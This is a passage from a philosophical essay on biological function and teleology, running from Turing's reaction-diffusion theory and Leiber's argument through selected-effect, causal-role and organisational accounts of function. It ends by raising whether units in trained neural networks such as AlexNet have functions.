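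None of these steps includes a purpose. Reactions and diffusion raise concentrations in one place, and tentacles grow there. The two-cell example resembles the failed training run with a learning rate of 0.6, where every step moved the output further from 3. The engineer considered that run a failure, while Turing saw runaway growth as the beginning of a pattern, but neither calculation depends on whether anyone cares about the result.

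Turing did use some functional language. He wrote that "the function of genes is presumed to be purely catalytic", that some morphogens have other "duties", and that the chemicals driving a reaction are its "fuel". Statements about effects can replace these words without loss. For example, his remark about genes means that they speed up reactions and do nothing else that matters to the model. *Complexity and self-organization in Turing* (Petitot, 2015) takes its opening heading from a later phrase of Turing's about converting chemical information into a geometrical form. Here too, "information" need only mean that different genes lead to different shapes.

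Turing had no experimental confirmation, but some has come since. Greif, Kubiak and Stacewicz (2023), in *Turing's Biological Philosophy*, cite laboratory work on chemical patterns of this kind from the early 1990s and a 1995 study of the skin markings of a marine angelfish. They also cite Raspopovic and colleagues, who argued in 2014 that a Turing-type network of the molecules Bmp, Sox9 and Wnt controls the patterning of digits, and that other chemical gradients adjust the result. But the arrangement of leaves, one of Turing's main interests, has proved far more complicated than the simplest reaction-diffusion models.

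The mathematics also applies far outside biology. *Forging patterns and making waves from biology to geology* (Ball, 2015) reports that Turing's paper has influenced fields as distant as criminology and geomorphology, the study of landforms. Nobody thinks a landform has a function, so showing that a pattern arises in Turing's way doesn't show whether it has one.

### Turing, Wardlaw and Thompson on purpose

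The most explicit rejection of purposes comes from a typescript of 1952 by Turing and the botanist Claude Wardlaw. In a passage that Greif and colleagues quote, Turing and Wardlaw (1952), in *A diffusion reaction theory of morphogenesis in plants*, give their readers a choice. We can adopt "vitalistic and teleological conceptions of living organisms", or claim that important physical laws about organic molecules remain undiscovered. Otherwise we must regard an organism as a special kind of system that obeys the general laws of physics and chemistry. (Vitalism is the view that life depends on a special force or principle.)

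The typescript's title page credits Turing with the theory and makes him responsible for its physics and mathematics, while Wardlaw "tried to give the theory an appropriate botanical setting". Either man could therefore have written the remark about vitalism. The paper was first published in 1992, in Turing's *Collected Works*. Hodges, in *The Alan Turing Bibliography*, presumes that Turing preferred to let Wardlaw publish a commentary on the theory by himself, so the delay is no sign that Turing disowned the paper.

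The passage rules out special forces and laws, but it doesn't obviously rule out functions. Someone can hold that a heart obeys ordinary physics and also that its function is to pump blood, as most defenders of function do today. The passage is a problem only for those who think a purpose acts on matter as an additional cause.

Turing also reportedly told his student Robin Gandy that he wanted his theory to "defeat the argument from design". Traditionally, this is the argument that living things appear designed and therefore had a designer. Greif and colleagues think Turing meant any theory that makes growth depend on higher forces or on laws that apply only to living things. Neither reading makes him an opponent of Darwin, since natural selection is the best-known alternative to a designer. But Greif and colleagues add that many biologists of the time, including D'Arcy Thompson, suspected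 that Darwin's theory still involved some kind of purpose.

The Scottish biologist and classical scholar D'Arcy Thompson published *On Growth and Form* in 1917 and a larger edition in 1942. *D'Arcy Wentworth Thompson, 1860–1948* (2000) quotes his claim that the form of an object is a "diagram of forces", by which he meant that we can work out from a thing's shape which forces have acted on it. Turing took from him the general problem of how physical laws produce biological form, but used different mathematics and looked at earlier stages of growth. Thompson thought natural selection had a purely negative role, which was "to weed, to prune, to cut down and to cast into the fire". On this view, selection removes unfit forms but does not explain how any form arises.

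Leiber places Turing in a tradition, going back to Thompson, that expels final causes from biology as a physical science. Thompson's own attitude was milder. In the opening chapter of *On Growth and Form*, which MacTutor reprints in part, he observed without objecting that people have reasoned by way of the final cause "time out of mind". He recalled Aristotle's example of a house, which exists so that people can live in it but also because builders laid one stone upon another. Thompson followed physicists in explaining form by what came before, not by ends. But he also compared mechanism and teleology to the interwoven warp and woof of a cloth, and warned against holding to one while despising the other. Thompson therefore supports leaving final causes out of a physical explanation of form, but not banning them throughout biology.

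Turing's position may have been similar. Stacewicz and colleagues hypothesise that he used mechanism as a method of inquiry and remained agnostic about the ultimate nature of what he studied. They list eight marks of classical mechanism, but the only indispensable one is that a system's behaviour comes from the activities and interactions of its parts. Turing's tissue has this mark, and it obeys the same laws as lifeless matter. It lacks another mark, a stable structure, because its structure is what the theory has to explain. If their hypothesis is right, Turing could leave purposes out of an explanation without denying that they exist.

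Greif and colleagues go further and suggest that vitalists would find more to like in Turing's scattered metaphysical remarks than mechanists would. They point out that he never said exactly what causes the disturbances that start a pattern, which in principle leaves room for higher forces. This argument seems weak, because Turing named ordinary candidates, such as Brownian movement, the random jostling of small particles. Greif and colleagues also cite his early speculations about spirit and his belief that the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. These show that he was open to some odd ideas, but he didn't use any of them to explain form.

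### Leiber's argument

Leiber put forward his argument in 2001 and returned to it a year later. Leiber (2002), in *Philosophy, engineering, biology, and history*, describes it as a vindication of Turing's views on the cognitive and physical sciences. In outline, and with one unstated premise filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Biology as a physical science explains living things by physics and chemistry alone, without function, intentionality or final causes.
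2. Evolutionary explanations are historical narratives, and they use the same vocabulary of purposes and intentions as human history.
3. Evolutionary explanations are therefore not part of biology as a physical science, although they may help scientists to come up with ideas.
4. Only a natural science can give the cognitive sciences a foundation in natural science. (This is the unstated premise.)
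5. Evolutionary biology therefore cannot give the cognitive sciences such a foundation, and cannot unify them with the natural sciences.

Leiber rejects the idea that evolutionary biology is the "real science" on which a theory of mind or society should rest. If Leiber is right, explaining a way of reasoning by the problems it solved for our ancestors, for example, only replaces one story about purposes with another. In the comparison with the child machine, Leiber describes nature as an earnest scientist who sends different versions of the machine to school, hoping one will pass the test, and who knows that the course of the experiments is history and accident.

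Leiber's argument is worth taking seriously, because people do slip from "this trait helped our ancestors to survive" to "nature gave us this trait to help us survive". It also had support in the biology of Turing's time. Greif and colleagues quote the historian Garland Allen on mechanists who thought that true science looked for immediate material causes, as physics and chemistry did, rather than hypothetical historical ones. But Leiber's premises may not justify so strong a conclusion.

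### Is biology a physical science without functions?

Premise 1 holds for Turing's 1952 theory. As a statement about all of biology, it goes well beyond Turing's paper, which claims that known laws are sufficient to explain many facts about growth. A theory that explains growth can still leave out other things biologists want to explain.

Leiber could also defend the premise by treating it as a definition, so that "biology as a physical science" means the part of biology that uses only physics and chemistry. The premise is then true but largely uninformative. It excludes evolutionary biology by definition, which leaves open whether evolutionary biology is a natural science. Much of geology would likewise fall outside "physics that uses no dates", but that would be no reason to doubt that geology is a science.

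Turing did not clearly hold that evolutionary explanations lie outside science, either. Greif and colleagues find that he set natural selection aside when he explained form, but did not deny that it occurs. He used it as an analogy for learning, both in his 1948 report and in his comparison of the child machine with evolution. They suggest he had practical reasons for leaving it out of his account of form. Biologists can watch a single embryo develop, whereas selection acts on populations over many generations, and it is often hard to say where a population begins and ends or which features of the environment mattered. Turing could also describe his morphogens mathematically without knowing what they were made of, but an evolutionary theory based on so little knowledge of genes would have explained much less.

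Turing and Wardlaw also had their own reason for favoring a physical explanation: similar forms occur in plants that are not closely related, and common groups of genes cannot account for this. They thought the same kind of physical process was most likely at work in each plant, though they did not rule out different processes leading to similar results. Darwin's theory was better suited to explaining how related organisms came to differ. This is a good reason to prefer a physical explanation for these similarities, but not to call Darwin's theory unscientific.

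### Does history make an explanation unscientific?

Premise 2 claims both that evolutionary explanations are historical and that they depend on the vocabulary of purposes. These claims need separate treatment because many explanations are historical without mentioning purposes. For example, a geologist explains a crater by the impact of a meteorite long ago. Nobody can repeat the impact, yet the explanation relies on physics and leads the geologist to expect certain minerals and a certain arrangement of rock. Those expectations may turn out to be wrong, as laboratory predictions sometimes do.

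Turing's account of how embryos develop itself includes some history. In his two-cell example, either cell can end up with more X, and a chance disturbance decides which. He remarked that examining an organism closely just after the instability has set in might tell us how it will develop, but examining it any earlier never could. To explain why this cell and not the other has more X, we have to refer to a past accident. If referring to accidents excluded an explanation from physical science, part of Turing's own explanation would be excluded too.

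Leiber could reply that accidents matter much more in evolution than in the embryo, where they mostly cancel out because the possible results are far less varied than the disturbances that lead to them. A chance irregularity may decide the direction of an embryo's main axis without affecting much else. In evolution, an early accident might open one line of descent and close off another. This difference is real, and it makes the history of a particular species hard to predict or to reduce to a formula. Greif and colleagues accept something similar when they say that no successful mathematical model captures the development of a whole evolutionary lineage. But a subject can be hard to predict and still be scientific, as meteorology is.

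The claim about vocabulary is more important for Leiber's conclusion, and we can test it with a small calculation. Suppose that half the beetles on a hillside are dark and half are pale, that offspring have their parents' colour, and that all survivors have equally many young. In each generation, 60 per cent of the dark beetles and 40 per cent of the pale ones survive to breed. The proportion of dark beetles rises from 50 per cent to 60, then to about 69, and then to 77. Like the sums for the two cells, this calculation explains a change by rates. It doesn't mention purpose, and we don't have to pretend that anyone intended the beetles to become darker. Fisher, Haldane and Wright had developed much more sophisticated mathematics of this kind by the early 1930s, well before Turing wrote about embryos.

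A biologist would also want to know why more of the dark beetles survive. Perhaps birds notice pale beetles on dark rock. Leiber might say that "notice", an intentional word, returns the narrative to the vocabulary of human history, but the word describes the birds, which presumably do notice things, and not natural selection. We can avoid assumptions about minds by recording how many beetles of each colour the birds eat. That matters if we want to explain minds by evolution, since an explanation of how noticing evolved shouldn't rely on noticing.

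So evolutionary explanations can describe what happened without referring to purposes. Biologists still say that the dark colour is "for" concealment, which may be shorthand for the history or a claim about something more. Leiber's premise 2 would need the second interpretation, and a reason to think that biologists cannot avoid it.

### Would a foundation have to be a natural science?

"Foundation" can mean different things in premise 4, though the premise sounds nearly trivial. If it means that we could derive a theory of thinking from evolutionary biology, Leiber is probably right that there is no such foundation, and he would be even if evolutionary biology were as respectable as chemistry. We can't learn how memory works from the fact that good memories helped our ancestors survive, just as we can't learn how the child machine's memory stores a sentence from knowing why an experimenter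 enlarged it.

A more modest foundation would limit the possible theories, and Turing hoped embryology would provide something like this. In a February 1951 letter to the zoologist J. Z. Young, which Greif and colleagues quote, he wrote that the brain must have a structure that "the genetical embryological mechanism" can achieve, and he hoped his new theory would make the resulting restrictions clearer. This partly fits Leiber's reading, because Turing was looking to the growth of the embryo and not to evolution. But it also counts against Leiber, because if the chemistry of growth restricts what a brain can be like, and the structure of the brain affects how people think, then the natural and cognitive sciences are connected. Greif and colleagues doubt that the theory could deal with anything as complicated as the brain, but their doubt does not affect what Turing hoped for.

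### How a pattern forms and why it stays

Leiber could use Thompson's remark about weeding to defend a stronger position than the argument about narratives. He could admit that evolutionary biology is a science and still say that it explains nothing about an organism that physics and chemistry haven't already explained. He could argue that once we know how a pattern forms, we don't need selection to explain it.

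Turing suggested that a chemical instability could produce the patches on an animal's dappled coat, and he calculated an example that looks quite like dappling. He pointed out that the pattern would have to be present in some hidden form when the foetus was only a few inches long, because later the morphogens could not diffuse far enough. Suppose that a herd once contained dappled and plain animals, that predators caught fewer of the dappled ones, and that nearly all the animals are now dappled. The chemistry explains how each coat developed. It would explain a plain coat equally well, since a slight difference in the reaction rates can make the tissue stable. But Turing's explanation starts from the rates, so to explain why the herd now consists of animals with these rates and not others, we have to refer to the predators.

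Turing seems to have been aware of this limit. He wrote that we could leave the genes out of the discussion once we take the reaction rates as given, but only "if a comparison of organisms is not in question". Explaining why a trait has spread requires such a comparison.

Explaining how a pattern forms does sometimes make a supposed purpose unnecessary. Flowers very often have five petals and rarely have seven. Turing noticed that if petals came only from waves around a ring, neighbouring numbers should be about equally common, so the simple theory fails. He believed that a fuller theory of how plants arrange their parts would account for the difference. If he was right, five petals are common because of how plants grow, and we don't need to explain them by any advantage of having five. A biologist who assumes that every feature has been useful will invent purposes for features that have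 none. This is the best reason to follow Thompson's advice and look at the physics first.

The image of weeding can also mislead, because repeated removal has a cumulative effect when something keeps supplying new things to remove. In Turing's P-type machine, pain signals only cancel entries in the table, and random choice supplies new ones. After enough lessons the table produces the responses the teacher wanted, which one random filling of the gaps would almost certainly not have achieved. The table explains what the machine does when it reads a 1, but we have to mention the cancellations to explain why the table contains that entry and not one of the others the machine tried.

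## Can biology do without function and final cause?

### Kant's blade of grass

The most famous reason for thinking that biology can't do without function and final cause comes from Kant. In *Critique of Judgment* (1790, §§75-77), he called it absurd to hope that another Newton might one day explain how a mere blade of grass comes about through natural laws "unordered by any intention". According to *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas 2025), Kant thought that organisms resemble artefacts because the powers of matter alone would be very unlikely to produce such intricate order. But organisms also grow, repair themselves and reproduce, and each of their parts is both a means and an end for the others. The leaves of the grass, for instance, make sugar for the roots, which draw up water for the leaves.

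Kant held that we never observe purposes in nature but "merely add this concept" in our thinking, as a guide. He did not conclude that anyone had intended the grass, and he thought it presumptuous to deny that nature might contain a hidden mechanism that produces organisms without intention. He believed people need the guide because the human mind understands particular things through general concepts. General laws of nature leave open countless arrangements of matter, so the one that makes a living blade of grass looks like an accident until we think of it as planned. Kant could conceive of a mind that grasped particular things directly and would not need this guide. He therefore defended a very strong version of the practical claim and left the independence claim undecided. In the *Methodology of the Teleological Power of Judgment*, he puts no limit on the search for mechanical explanations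 and denies only that people can manage with them alone.

Nahas notes that the biologist Ernst Haeckel later called Darwin the Newton of the grass blade. Natural selection produces well-fitted parts without anyone intending them, but it works only on things that already reproduce. It therefore explains how grasses came from other plants better than it explains how organisms arose at all. Turing's model of reactions and diffusion also starts from living cells. These gaps don't show that Kant was right, because he gave no way to tell a permanent limit of the human mind from a question biologists haven't answered yet.

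### A heart that cannot pump

Most defenders of function today argue from malfunction instead. A failing heart makes noise and moves little blood, but, as with the flooded chip, nothing in a list of these effects makes this a failure. To call it a failure, we have to say that the heart is for pumping.

Bauer (2007), in *Normativity without Artifice*, points out that a thing can have a function it doesn't perform, or even couldn't perform. A student raises a hand to get the teacher's attention, and that is the raised hand's function even if the teacher never looks up. Samuel Langley built a launching apparatus to give his flying machine, the Aerodrome, its initial lift, although the laws of physics made it impossible for the apparatus to work. Functions therefore seem to involve a standard, something a thing is supposed to do.

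A heart can malfunction even if it does as much as most hearts do. If a disease damaged nearly every heart in a species, the damaged hearts would be statistically normal but still diseased. Comparison with most hearts therefore can't supply the standard for malfunction. Langley's aim set the standard for his apparatus, but nobody had an aim when hearts evolved, so defenders of function have to find the standard somewhere else.

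### Wright's two conditions

In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition that covers organs and artefacts alike. The function of X is Z if and only if:

1. Z is a consequence of X's being there, and
2. X is there because it does Z.

Godfrey-Smith remarks in *Functions* that this definition is short compared with those philosophers had grown used to in the 1960s, which ran to at least six lines. It correctly identifies circulating blood as the heart's function. Circulation and noise are both consequences of having a heart, but animals have hearts because hearts circulate blood, not because they make a noise. The second condition also makes the definition teleological, since it explains a thing's presence by one of its effects.

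Christopher Boorse, in *Wright on functions* (1976), replied with a counterexample. A scientist builds a laser that draws chlorine gas through a rubber hose. He switches it on and notices a leak in the hose, but the escaping gas knocks him unconscious before he can repair it, and the leak continues. The release of gas is a consequence of the break in the hose, which satisfies the first condition. The break is also still there because it releases gas, since otherwise the scientist would have mended it. By Wright's definition, then, the function of the break is to release gas, but the break clearly has no function.

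Wright eventually conceded a similar case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who grips a pole and receives an electric current that prevents him from letting go. He is still holding the pole because his grip lets the current through, but letting the current through is not what his grip is for. In 2010 Wright amended his definition to require that the effect be a "virtue", which for natural selection means that it must be adaptive. This excludes the current and the gas, but a sceptic can then ask what makes survival a virtue rather than just an outcome. The original definition also has trouble with malfunction. If a heart cannot pump at all, circulation is not a consequence of its being there, so under the first condition the heart lacks the very function it is failing to perform.

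### Pumping and noise

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander kept Wright's idea that an effect can explain why something is there, but dropped his first condition and made the history more specific. In 1991, Neander defined an organ's function as whatever organs of that type did that helped an animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for the organ. Functions defined this way are called selected-effect functions.

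To see how it separates pumping from noise, we can imagine 100 early animals whose hearts pump either strongly or weakly and are either loud or quiet. Strong hearts are usually loud. Sixty per cent of the animals with strong hearts survive to breed, compared with 40 per cent of those with weak hearts, and the noise makes no difference to survival.

| Heart | Animals at the start | Survival rate | Survivors |
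|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and loud | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| Strong and quiet | 10 | 60% | 6 |
| Weak and loud | 10 | 40% | 4 |
| Weak and quiet | 40 | 40% | 16 |

The proportion of strong hearts rises from 50 per cent to 60 (30 of the 50 survivors). Loud hearts also become more common, rising from 50 per cent to 56, but only because loudness tends to accompany strength. Among animals with equally strong hearts, the loud and the quiet survive at the same rate.

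Millikan and Neander replace the heart's final cause with an efficient cause in the past. Animals have hearts today partly because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which helped those ancestors survive and pass on their genes. On this account, "the heart is there in order to pump" refers to what earlier hearts did, not to a future effect that brings the heart into being.

They also account for malfunction. A heart that cannot pump comes from the same line of ancestors as one that can, so it has the same function. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, stresses that a device may be unable to do what it is for. She defines functions in terms of copying, so her version applies beyond genes to anything that people or animals reproduce because of what earlier examples did. The break in the hose has no function, because it isn't a copy of earlier breaks that released gas. Godfrey-Smith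 adapts another case from Boorse, in which a small rock in a stream holds up a larger one and would wash away if it didn't. The small rock has no function either, because rocks don't reproduce.

Garson (2024) argues in *Functions and Populations* that biologists often use function statements to give causal explanations. For example, when they say that a zebra's stripes have the function of deterring biting flies, they are explaining what caused zebras to have stripes.

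A history can, however, give the wrong answer if it goes back too far. Natural selection once favoured the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors for flight, but no one thinks that flippers are for flying. Some philosophers therefore count only recent selection. Selection can continue after every animal has a trait, by removing harmful mutations as they arise, but it needs variation. Schwartz suggested in 1999 that a trait keeps its function through a period without variation as long as it remains useful.

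New traits are harder for this account to deal with. The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* describes a mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new kind of sugar. The mutation helps the bacterium at once, but it hasn't been selected for, so on this account it has no function yet. A defender can say that the trait is merely useful until selection has had time to act. This sounds odd in ordinary English. It also sounds odd to say that William Harvey, writing more than two centuries before Darwin's *Origin*, was talking about natural selection when he explained what the heart does. Millikan and Neander reply that they are not describing what people have in mind, and that Harvey could identify the heart's function without knowing what makes it the function.

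The account may also look circular. A heart that can't pump seems to count as a heart only because of its function, yet that function depends on what other hearts did. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg answered that biologists can first trace the line of inheritance from organ to organ, then find the stretches where selection favoured a particular effect. Neither step requires knowing the organ's function beforehand.

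### Functions without purposes

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected the idea that functions explain why parts are there. Earlier philosophers had tried to deduce the presence of the heart from the animal's need for circulation. But an artificial pump can also circulate blood, so we can deduce only that the animal has something that circulates its blood. A part can also have a function that another part could perform without it. The left kidney, for example, has the function of removing waste even when the right one could manage alone. Even a valid deduction might explain nothing. We can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, but the shadow doesn't explain why the building is that tall.

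Cummins made an exception for artefacts. We can explain why a sundial has an upright piece by saying that the piece casts a shadow that tells the time, because its maker put it there for that reason. Suppose instead that the "sundial" is really a lump of stone that fell onto a mosaic when an ancient building collapsed, and that local people have told the time by it for centuries. The stone has the function of showing the time, but this cannot explain how it got there. Nobody decided to put hearts or chlorophyll where they are either, so Cummins concluded that philosophers were mistaken about what functions explain.

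His alternative is that functions explain what the larger system can do. The heart's ability to pump helps explain how an animal circulates its blood, and muscle fibres' ability to contract helps explain how the heart pumps. A part's causal-role function is what it contributes to some capacity of the whole. Having such a function requires neither a history nor a purpose, and a physiologist can discover it by dissecting the animal.

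Heart noise is a more awkward case for Cummins than for Millikan and Neander. The heart's throb contributes to the sound of the whole circulatory system, so his account seems to give the heart the function of throbbing. Cummins answered that such an analysis explains very little, because the throb is neither much simpler than the sound of the whole system nor different in kind. Pumping, by contrast, explains something quite unlike itself, such as how oxygen reaches the toes. But this answer makes function depend partly on which explanations are worth giving. His account also has trouble with malfunction. A heart that has lost the ability to pump no longer contributes to circulation, so Cummins can say only that it lacks a capacity that other hearts have.

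Defenders of selected-effect functions can accept what Cummins says about shadows. A heart's present pumping does not explain why the heart is there, but the pumping of earlier hearts came first and so could be a cause. Cummins objected that the processes that build an organ do not depend on what the organ will do. This is true of a single embryo, but as we saw with the dappled herd, it doesn't show that what earlier organs did is irrelevant to why the population consists of animals with the genes for such organs.

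Perhaps nobody has to choose between the two accounts, since they compete only if "function" must always mean the same thing. Godfrey-Smith resists merging them, remarking that "unity is not always a good thing". A physiologist who wants to know how blood reaches the toes is looking for a causal role, while a biologist who wants to know why zebras have stripes is looking for a history.

### Could biologists drop purposes altogether?

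Some philosophers would keep the causal roles and drop the standards. According to Bigelow and Pargetter's *Functions*, eliminativists assume that a function would have to be a present property that actively causes things. Pumping is such a property, but *being for* pumping doesn't seem to be, since a heart that is for pumping could behave exactly like one that isn't.

Bauer wants to defend natural purposes but presents their critics' arguments fairly. One critic, the philosopher Paul Davies, argues that design requires a designer. On his view, intentions fix the functions of artefacts, but nothing fixes the functions of natural systems. He leaves it to psychologists to explain any impression we have that stable, self-perpetuating systems are purposeful. William James made a similar objection in 1890. He complained that we treat survival as if it were a goal existing in the physical world,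 although a body's organs are indifferent to it. He thought survival could enter a purely physical description only as "an hypothesis made by an onlooker about the future".

Pointing out that hearts were selected for pumping and not for making noise does not answer these critics. The Moon's gravity causes the tides and its magnetic field does not, but nobody infers that the gravity is *for* the tides. Every science distinguishes causes from things that merely accompany them, and a defender of natural purposes has to explain why the distinction amounts to something more in biology. The defender would have to show, for example, that animals with weak hearts broke a rule and did not just die more often.

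According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most selected-effect theorists mean their standards to be descriptive, so no statement about what ought to happen follows from a function alone. On their account, a heart malfunctions when it can't do what earlier hearts did that explains why such hearts exist now. The critics can accept this as a fact about the heart and its ancestors and deny only that it should be called "purpose", which would make the dispute largely about the word.

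Whether biologists could stop using the vocabulary is less clear. Science and Belief's *Is Teleology a Useful Concept in Biology?* (2013) reports a talk by the biologist Harvey McMahon, who observed that teleological language persists in biology despite journal editors' efforts to remove it. That shows only that biologists find it useful, and a useful picture may be false, as Bauer says of the atom drawn as a tiny solar system. Rama (2022) argues more convincingly in *Agential Teleosemantics* that eliminativists have difficulty saying how living systems differ from systems such as clouds and planets, which have no functions. Georg Toepfer, as summarized by Moss and Nicholson (2012) in *On nature and normativity*, goes further and argues that biologists need teleology even to pick out an organism as a single thing, because what unites its processes is that together they maintain the whole.

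A critic could reply that "these processes maintain one another" is itself a causal statement. Biology can therefore do without final causes if they must be something more than ordinary causes. But it must still distinguish what an organ contributes from what it merely happens to do, and every party to the debate, including Cummins, keeps some version of that distinction.

### Parts that maintain what maintains them

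In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) develop a theory of function, the organisational account, from the kind of unity that Toepfer describes. On this account, a part has a function if it helps to maintain an organised system that in turn maintains the part. The heart pumps blood, and some of that blood brings the heart muscle the oxygen it needs to keep beating. The heart's noise contributes nothing to this loop, so making noise is not one of its functions. The account resembles Kant's description of parts that are means and ends for one another, but it treats the loop as a fact about the organism rather than a guide for human thinking.

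Like Wright, supporters of the organisational account hold that a part's effect helps explain why the part is there. They look for the explanation within the life of a single organism rather than in its ancestry. The bacterium's new enzyme can therefore have a function immediately, as long as digesting the sugar helps keep the cell alive and the cell keeps making the enzyme. They can also offer a standard that doesn't come from an onlooker, since an organism whose parts stop contributing will cease to exist. Wayne Christensen, another contributor whom Moss and Nicholson discuss, takes roughly this approach when he tries to base standards on the organisation of living things.

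But a heart that has stopped for good contributes nothing, so it is harder on this account than on Neander's to say that it still has a function. Ovaries are also a problem, because producing eggs does little to keep the animal alive. The account can include them only by counting parents and offspring as parts of one continuing organisation.

Garson (2017) argues in *Against Organizational Functions* that the account gives functions to things that have none, and that three ways of avoiding this all fail. In Godfrey-Smith's example, a small rock holds up a large one, and the large one's weight keeps the small one in place. Each rock helps to maintain an arrangement that maintains it, so the account seems to give each a function. Supporters can answer that two rocks are not organised enough, since an organism produces its own parts and repairs them. This reply is reasonable, but it relies mostly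 on the word "organised", so a theory of function has to say how much organisation is enough.

### Mayr's two kinds of cause

In 1961 Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started to migrate on the night of 25 August. One answer is that the days had grown short enough to make the bird ready to leave, and a mass of cold air arrived that day. These are proximate causes, which act on the individual bird. Another answer is that warblers eat insects and would starve in a northern winter, so selection favored genes that make them fly south in response to such signals. Mayr called these the ultimate causes. Both answers are correct, and a complete explanation needs both.

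This distinction makes Turing's chemistry compatible with selected-effect functions. Chemical reactions and diffusion in the embryo are proximate causes of an animal's coat pattern, while the reason predators spared so many animals with that pattern is an ultimate cause. (Mayr called the study of proximate causes "functional biology", which is confusing here because selected-effect functions belong with the ultimate causes.) Mayr's distinction also weakens Leiber's argument. If Turing and Wardlaw wanted to explain growth by physics and chemistry alone, they wanted a complete proximate explanation, which doesn't compete with an ultimate one.

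Turing's work fits less comfortably with Mayr's theory of proximate causes. As Nahas relates, Mayr announced in 1974 that the problem of teleology had been entirely resolved. He claimed that an organism's behaviour is directed at goals because it follows a genetic program produced by natural selection. But in Turing's theory genes only affect the rates of reactions, and do not specify where each tentacle of *Hydra* should go. Proximate and ultimate causes are also not wholly separate. If plants can easily grow five petals but only rarely seven, their chemistry limits the variation available to selection, and so is part of the ultimate explanation.

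Rosenberg has argued that functional explanations are provisional, to be replaced eventually by proximate explanations in terms of large molecules. Lange (2004) disputes this in *The autonomy of functional biology*. Denis Walsh also rejects it, in a paper summarised by Moss and Nicholson. He argues that a causal explanation shows how a mechanism produces an effect, while a teleological one shows how a means leads to a goal. Each is complete in its own way, and we would lose something by giving up either. Day length and hormones could fully explain the warbler's departure that night, but they would not explain why a bird that relied on the first snowfall instead would probably leave no descendants.

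### Competence without comprehension

Daniel Dennett finds in both Darwin's and Turing's work the idea that something can make a perfect and beautiful machine without knowing how to make it. The title of his paper *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* comes from Robert MacKenzie, a critic who attacked Darwin in 1868 and was appalled by this idea. Dennett thinks MacKenzie understood Darwin very well, and that the idea is true. Natural selection produced eyes and wings without understanding optics or flight.

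Dennett describes Turing's inversion as the idea that a perfect computing machine doesn't have to know what arithmetic is. Suppose a machine has the tape "111+11", where each 1 is a stroke. It follows two rules: replace the plus sign with a stroke, then erase the last stroke. The result is "11111", so the machine has added three and two, although neither rule refers to numbers. Dennett calls this competence without comprehension. In his view, Darwin's theory unites the world of physics with the world of meaning and purpose, and Darwin's and Turing's inversions together help explain how people became able to recognise the reasons for nature's adaptations.

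If he is right, Leiber has drawn his line in the wrong place. Evolution would connect the study of minds with natural science because it shows how understanding can arise from processes that lack it. But the parallel between Darwin and Turing is not exact. Darwin explained organisms without a comprehending maker. Turing showed that a machine can do arithmetic without comprehension, but somebody who understood arithmetic still had to choose the two rules. Without that person, it is less obvious that the strokes represent numbers.

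Dennett also goes beyond Darwin's mechanism when he speaks of reasons. Animals with strong hearts survived, and we can say why strong hearts are good to have, but no one had that reason in mind at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Dennett sometimes wrote as if Mother Nature had purposes, at a time when he seemed to treat even human intentionality as a useful way of describing people. Someone who thinks that human beings really have intentions will see nature's purposes as only a metaphor.

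### Fodor's objection to selection-for

Jerry Fodor thought the lack of a maker was a serious problem. In 2008, and again in a 2010 book with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, he argued that natural selection provides no basis for distinguishing a trait that is selected for from one that merely comes along with it. If he was right, the selected-effect account cannot distinguish a trait's function from its side effects, as it was meant to do.

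We can put his argument in terms of the 100 animals. Suppose now that every strong heart is loud and every weak heart is quiet, with 50 animals of each kind. If 30 of the strong-hearted animals and 20 of the weak-hearted ones survive, strong hearts rise from 50 per cent to 60, and so do loud ones. Yet "selection for strength" and "selection for loudness" mean different things. If a breeder had chosen the animals, we could ask which trait the breeder wanted, but nature has no aims. Fodor thought the only other way to distinguish the two was a law of nature under which one trait leads to survival and the other does not. He denied that there are such laws, because what helps an animal depends so much on its circumstances, and concluded that there is no fact about which trait selection favoured.

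Several philosophers replied that causes can settle which trait was selected for. The survival figures for the two traits are the same, but loudness did not help keep the animals alive. They would have survived with a silent heart that pumped blood, but not with a loud one that didn't. Some modern implants pump blood in a continuous stream, and people live with them even though they may have hardly any pulse. Elliott Sober had made the distinction years earlier with a child's toy, a container of balls with layers of holes that get smaller towards the bottom. When the child shakes it, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level. If all the smallest balls are green, the toy has selected green balls, but it has selected them *for* being small. The sorting involves no preference for small balls, and painting them red would not change the result.

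Fodor didn't think that claims about what would have happened could rescue the theory of natural selection, since selection acts only on animals that actually exist. But this objection would apply to causal claims in general. When a red brick breaks a window, the glass breaks because of the brick's weight and speed, not its colour, even if every brick ever thrown was red. We can say this without appealing to a law about bricks and windows or to the thrower's thoughts about colour. Ned Block and Philip Kitcher defended natural selection along these lines in 2010, arguing that biologists can use the same causal distinctions as everyone else.

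In practice, biologists can often separate traits or effects that normally go together. The dark beetles on the hillside might survive because birds overlook them, or because dark beetles warm up faster in the morning. If biologists put a net over part of the hillside to keep birds out, and dark and pale beetles survived equally well under it, warmth could not have made the difference. Such a test may be impossible for a trait that spread millions of years ago, but there may still be an answer about which effect mattered, even if we can't find it.

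Fodor's argument has more force when several effects lie on the same causal path. Strong hearts moved blood, the blood carried oxygen, and the oxygen kept the muscles working. All three helped the ancestors survive, and no experiment could show that selection favoured just one of them. Biologists can cite whichever effect suits their question, but a philosopher who wants a function to determine the exact content of a thought cannot choose so freely.

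## Do the parts of a trained network have functions?

The engineers who build a picture sorter choose its layers, training photographs and loss formula, but not what any particular unit will do. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses the example of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that assigns pictures to 1,000 categories. AlexNet gives each category a probability and learns by gradient descent, the rule that changed the weight in the single-unit network. During training, some pattern of activity may come to accompany photographs of pandas and raise the probability of "panda". Nobody put the pattern there to do this or knew in advance that it would appear.

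If the pattern is nevertheless for detecting pandas, its function must come from something other than a designer's plan for it. It could come from the training that preserved the pattern, from what the pattern now contributes to the network, or from what people want the network to do.

### What training preserves

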